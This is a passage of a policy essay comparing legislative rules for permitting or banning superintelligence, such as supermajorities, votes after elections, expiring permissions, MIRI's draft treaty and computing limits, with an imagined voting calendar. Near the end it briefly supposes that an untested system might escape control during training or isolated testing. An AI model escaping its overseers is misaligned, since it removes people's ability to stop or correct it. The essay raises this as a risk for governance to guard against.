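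Like the American ban, the one proposed in ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* has no end date and no special procedure for lifting it, so if enacted, the British Parliament could repeal it by an ordinary act. Britain currently has no ban for a stricter repeal rule to protect. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 members of the two houses asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham in September 2026 to support the bill, and that the government answered that it was not the right approach.

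### Elections and the speed of AI

Regular elections come every two years for the U.S. House of Representatives, every four years in Sweden, and at most five years apart in Britain. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave a rough idea of how much AI can change between elections. He wrote that in four years AI models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He thought another year or two of progress at this rate would probably bring "a country of geniuses in a datacenter."

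Amodei's company sells these models, and his comparison is not a precise measurement. But even if progress were half as fast, test results from before a first vote would be for an outdated model by the time of a second vote four years later. Requiring identical wording at both votes makes this problem worse if the text names a particular model. If the text specifies tests instead, testers can run them on the current system shortly before the second vote.

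A limit on computing power also weakens during a long wait. Scher and colleagues point out that better algorithms and data let developers build more capable models with the same computing power, so a limit that was cautious at the first vote may be lax by the second.

However, an effective prohibition slows progress at home, so a four-year wait does harm mainly when foreign developers continue or when people need the benefits sooner. Amodei himself now wants developers to slow down so that work on the risks can keep up, and wrote in September that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

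### Would an election help?

An intervening election helps protect against a self-serving government, and that protection matters more here than for most decisions. If the system gave its owners as much power as Forethought fears, a governing party that controlled it might never have to face a fair election again, so the election before the second vote could be voters' last chance to stop that party.

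Voters can use that chance only if candidates take positions. About six weeks before the November 2026 congressional elections, Senator Sanders was still urging them to do so, saying "Candidates have got to start talking about it now" (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). A pending vote on superintelligence would probably get more attention than Finland's delayed bills did, but a recession or a scandal could still decide the election.

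If the proposal is sound and the testers have finished their work, the requirement to wait for an election is only an obstacle. It can also encourage companies to move abroad, because work carried out wholly outside the United Kingdom is not an offence under ControlAI's bill. A company facing a four-year wait in Britain could train its model elsewhere.

Lawmakers have proposed several ways to prevent this. In October 2026 the British government introduced a clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products (Smith 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). Inspecting a company against the wishes of its own government would be hard. The U.S. Senate bill to halt data center construction would instead ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. This is a stronger measure as long as those countries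 can't get the chips elsewhere.

An election requirement is most useful when the prohibition also covers work abroad, or when the other countries with large computing facilities have adopted similar rules. Otherwise, it may change where a company builds superintelligence without making anyone safer.

### The rules compared

The next table applies the five questions to the main domestic rules and the two international proposals.

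| Rule | Fewer wrongful approvals? | Independent judgment? | Fast enough? | Hard to evade? | Useful if rivals continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of all members | Yes, unless members trade votes | No | Yes | Depends on the trigger | Partly |
| Two chambers | If each makes its own inquiry | Partly | Yes | Depends on the trigger | Partly |
| Second vote after a set delay | If someone runs tests in between | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Partly |
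| Second vote after an election | Mainly against self-serving governments | Yes, from voters | No | Partly | No |
| Permission that expires | Little at the first vote | Only with new evidence | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Yes | Partly | Yes | No, because of the easily raised limit | Yes, if the United States and China join |
| Forethought's project | Partly | No, because the voters are investors | Yes | No, because companies can buy shares | Partly |

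Requiring approval from two thirds of all members reduces wrongful approvals if the extra votes come from members who have studied the evidence. The same legislators still make the decision, and the rule adds no delay, so members who believed a rival was close to building a superintelligence could act at once if enough of them agreed. The easiest way to evade the rule is to deny that a system is superintelligent, so that no vote is held.

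Requiring approval from two chambers adds a second judgment only if each chamber investigates for itself, which is unlikely when one party's leaders control both. The chambers can vote within days of each other, so the rule need not cause a long delay. A company can evade this rule, too, by denying that it applies. If rivals continue developing superintelligence, chambers controlled by different parties may be unable to agree on any response.

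Among repeated-vote rules, a fixed delay between votes best suits AI because the legislature can match it to the time the tests need. The same members usually vote both times, so any new judgment has to come from the testers. A fixed delay is hard to manipulate unless the rule allows waivers, and a six-month wait gives a rival much less time than a four-year one.

The intervening-election rule is the only domestic rule in the table that adds the judgment of people outside the legislature. But voters will mostly judge whom to trust, and they can't tell from a campaign whether a shutdown system works. Sponsors can shorten the public debate by choosing when to hold the first vote, but the legislature still has to wait for the election, even if a rival is close to building a superintelligence.

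Expiring permissions do little to prevent a mistaken first approval, and they may encourage one if members assume they can reverse it later. Their short terms suit a fast-changing technology, but automatic extensions and dependence on the system can make them permanent. If rivals keep developing the technology, expiring permissions let a legislature allow a limited step instead of refusing or permitting everything.

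Among these proposals, only the draft treaty would directly restrain rivals. Its council would include governments with opposed interests, so their agreement would be some evidence that a decision was sound, but they would all rely on one agency's tests. The council could act within a day or so. Its weak point is that six members might raise the limit. Forethought's project would need wide agreement among its founders before deploying a model, but they would all profit from deployment. The project would stop its members from racing one another, but countries outside it, possibly including China, could keep racing.

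### The case against a high threshold

Refusing to authorize superintelligence does permanent harm if people die waiting for cures. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about AI, many people could die because of a refusal that lasts one parliamentary term. Under a two-thirds rule, 101 members of a 300-seat chamber could impose that delay on the other 199.

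A rival may also build superintelligence first. Scher and colleagues want a halt, but they estimated in 2025 that if America paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. A two-year wait for an election would be four times as long. The Washington Examiner's *Say no to veto* (2026) similarly argues that a bill letting Congress veto export licenses for AI technology would add gridlock that could permanently damage American strength.

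Another objection is that a vote on whether to permit superintelligence neglects how people build it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the danger depends on how carefully developers train and inspect a system, and on whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster. If he is right, refusing a careful developer may only leave the work to a careless one.

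### The case for one

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues that humanity has been lucky to survive the nuclear age so far and will not get a second chance with AI that nobody controls. He thinks all governments could in principle agree on a prohibition, because none gains from a system that would strip every state of its sovereignty (Browne 2026). If he is right, the first country to build superintelligence would lose its sovereignty too.

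A catastrophe doesn't have to be likely to justify a high threshold. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. They point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against much less likely accidents that would kill far fewer people. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, the error-cost formula supports approval only if wrongly refusing would do more than a ninth as much harm as the catastrophe.

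Some people who build AI agree that the stakes are this uneven. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games." Their support for a ban is notable because a ban would hurt their employers, but the views of a few signatories don't show what most of their colleagues believe.

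The two sides make different assumptions about two facts.

| | Rivals would stop too | Rivals would continue |
|---|---|---|
| Careful developers could keep control | A high threshold mainly delays the benefits | The case against a high threshold is strongest |
| Nobody could keep control | A high threshold helps to prevent the disaster | A high threshold is justified but not enough without international enforcement |

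Whether rivals would stop depends partly on whether governments can check that others have stopped too. Scher and colleagues think this is possible, because training an advanced model takes thousands of expensive chips from a few suppliers. They also warn that checking will become harder as methods improve and chips spread. Testing today's models cannot settle whether a superintelligence could be controlled, because a method that restrains a weaker system may fail on a stronger one.

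The sides also disagree about how much of the benefit requires superintelligence. MIRI's draft treaty would allow exceptions for medical AI, so its supporters can argue that a ban need not stop the search for cures. Amodei forecasts progress from powerful general systems, and it is unclear how much of that progress narrower systems could deliver. Finally, the sides may disagree about how much researchers can learn about controlling superintelligence without building it.

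### One design on a calendar

The rules can offset some of one another's weaknesses. The example below combines them in an imagined single-chamber legislature with 300 members and elections every four years. In this example, all the rules are in the constitution and superintelligence is still some years away.

| Date | Step | Votes required |
|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | A ban on superintelligence takes effect, with the rules below | 200, after an election |
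| October 2029 | First vote on permission for one developer | 151 |
| November 2029 to April 2030 | Two teams separately test the developer's safety methods on its most capable legal system | None |
| May 2030 | The teams publish their results, four months before anyone can cast a ballot | None |
| September 2030 | General election | None |
| November 2030 | The teams repeat the tests on current systems | None |
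| December 2030 | Second vote on the same text | 200 |
| January to March 2031 | Courts decide any challenge to the procedure | None |
| April 2031 | The developer may train the system for up to 12 months | None beyond the second vote |
| By April 2032 | Permission to test the system in isolation for 12 months | 200 |
| By April 2033 | Permission for limited public use for 12 months, then yearly renewal | 200 each time |
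| At any time | Withdrawal of any permission | More than half of those voting |

The first vote needs only 151 members because it permits nothing dangerous. It starts the tests, and voters learn from it what the next parliament will decide. If 165 members vote yes in October 2029 and 204 vote yes after the election, the developer may begin training. If only 188 then support the next stage in 2032, the permission ends, although a clear majority still wants the project to continue.

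Withdrawing authorization takes a majority of only the members voting, so absent members can't keep a dangerous project going. If 240 members vote, 121 can stop it the same day. This works only if the system can be shut down. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most advanced systems to maintain the ability to suspend or shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

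Another American bill resembles the testing stage. It would create an evaluation program in the Department of Energy, with simulated attacks on advanced systems and outside assessments where feasible, to help Congress judge the risks of superintelligence. Congress Docket's summary describes the testing as classified, with reports going to the participants. Members of Congress might learn enough from such a program to vote, but someone would also have to publish the main findings for voters to learn enough to choose between candidates.

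In this example, 14 months pass between the two votes on training. If the first vote were held one month later, there would be too little time for testing and publication before the election, and the second vote would have to wait for the election of September 2034, nearly five years after the first. In countries that allow early elections, a government could avoid this delay by calling one, but it would probably do so only if it expected to win.

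### Where the design would fail

The first difficulty is choosing what triggers the special voting rules. MIRI's draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but nobody can safely test for that ability. The treaty therefore relies on a computing limit and presumes that anyone who exceeds it without permission is trying to build superintelligence. However, proposals for such limits differ by a factor of a thousand.

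| Proposal | Computing operations | What happens above that level |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10^24 | Ban, with exceptions |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10^25 | Pause until federal rules exist |
| Forethought's project | 10^27 | Members need the project's approval |

Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations to train. Only the lowest limit would have covered them. A legislature that sets a low limit will have to vote on many harmless systems, and members may start approving them without much thought. If the limit is high, developers could use a more efficient training method to build superintelligence without a vote.

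ControlAI's bill would instead restrict work that materially improves an AI system's ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technology, and the home secretary could add abilities to the list. It would also forbid AI systems from doing AI research with "material autonomy." Since AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies, prosecutors and developers could disagree about whether ordinary work there breaks the law.

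The illustration could use both kinds of trigger. An independent body could lower the computing limit or add an ability to the list on its own, while raising the limit or removing an ability would take 200 votes. Even so, its members could miss a dangerous system that stayed within the computing limit and showed none of the listed abilities.

Emergencies are harder to provide for, but a power to stop work quickly is fairly safe because people can restart the work later. Under ControlAI's bill, the home secretary could order a company to stop for up to six months, and could renew the order without a vote after giving Parliament reasons. A minister might misuse this power to punish a company or help its competitor, so a legislature should be able to cancel such orders.

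An emergency power to permit superintelligence would defeat the purpose of the design. If five sixths of the members could skip the election, as in some Nordic procedures, 250 members might vote to do so within a week of a frightening report about a rival. The government and the developer would both have reasons to exaggerate the report, and members would have little time to check it. The illustration therefore has no such exception. The drawback is that if the report were true and the country's own system were safe, even a unanimous legislature could not respond in time.

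The design also provides no way to prove that a system is safe before someone builds it. The teams would test existing models in 2030 and try to predict how a much more capable one would behave. If the prediction were wrong, the system might escape during training or isolated testing, before the next vote.

Finally, the rule is only as strong as the procedure for repealing it. In Britain, or in the United States if the rule were only a statute, a later legislature could repeal it by simple majority. Under Sweden's new amendment procedure, repealing the rule would take much the same votes as authorizing a project under it. If a constitution is easier to amend than that, supporters of a project that can't get 200 votes will try to change the constitution instead.

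A government might also withdraw from an international ban without its legislature's approval, then tell the legislature that the country no longer has time to wait. Withdrawal from any treaty against superintelligence should therefore require the same two-thirds vote.
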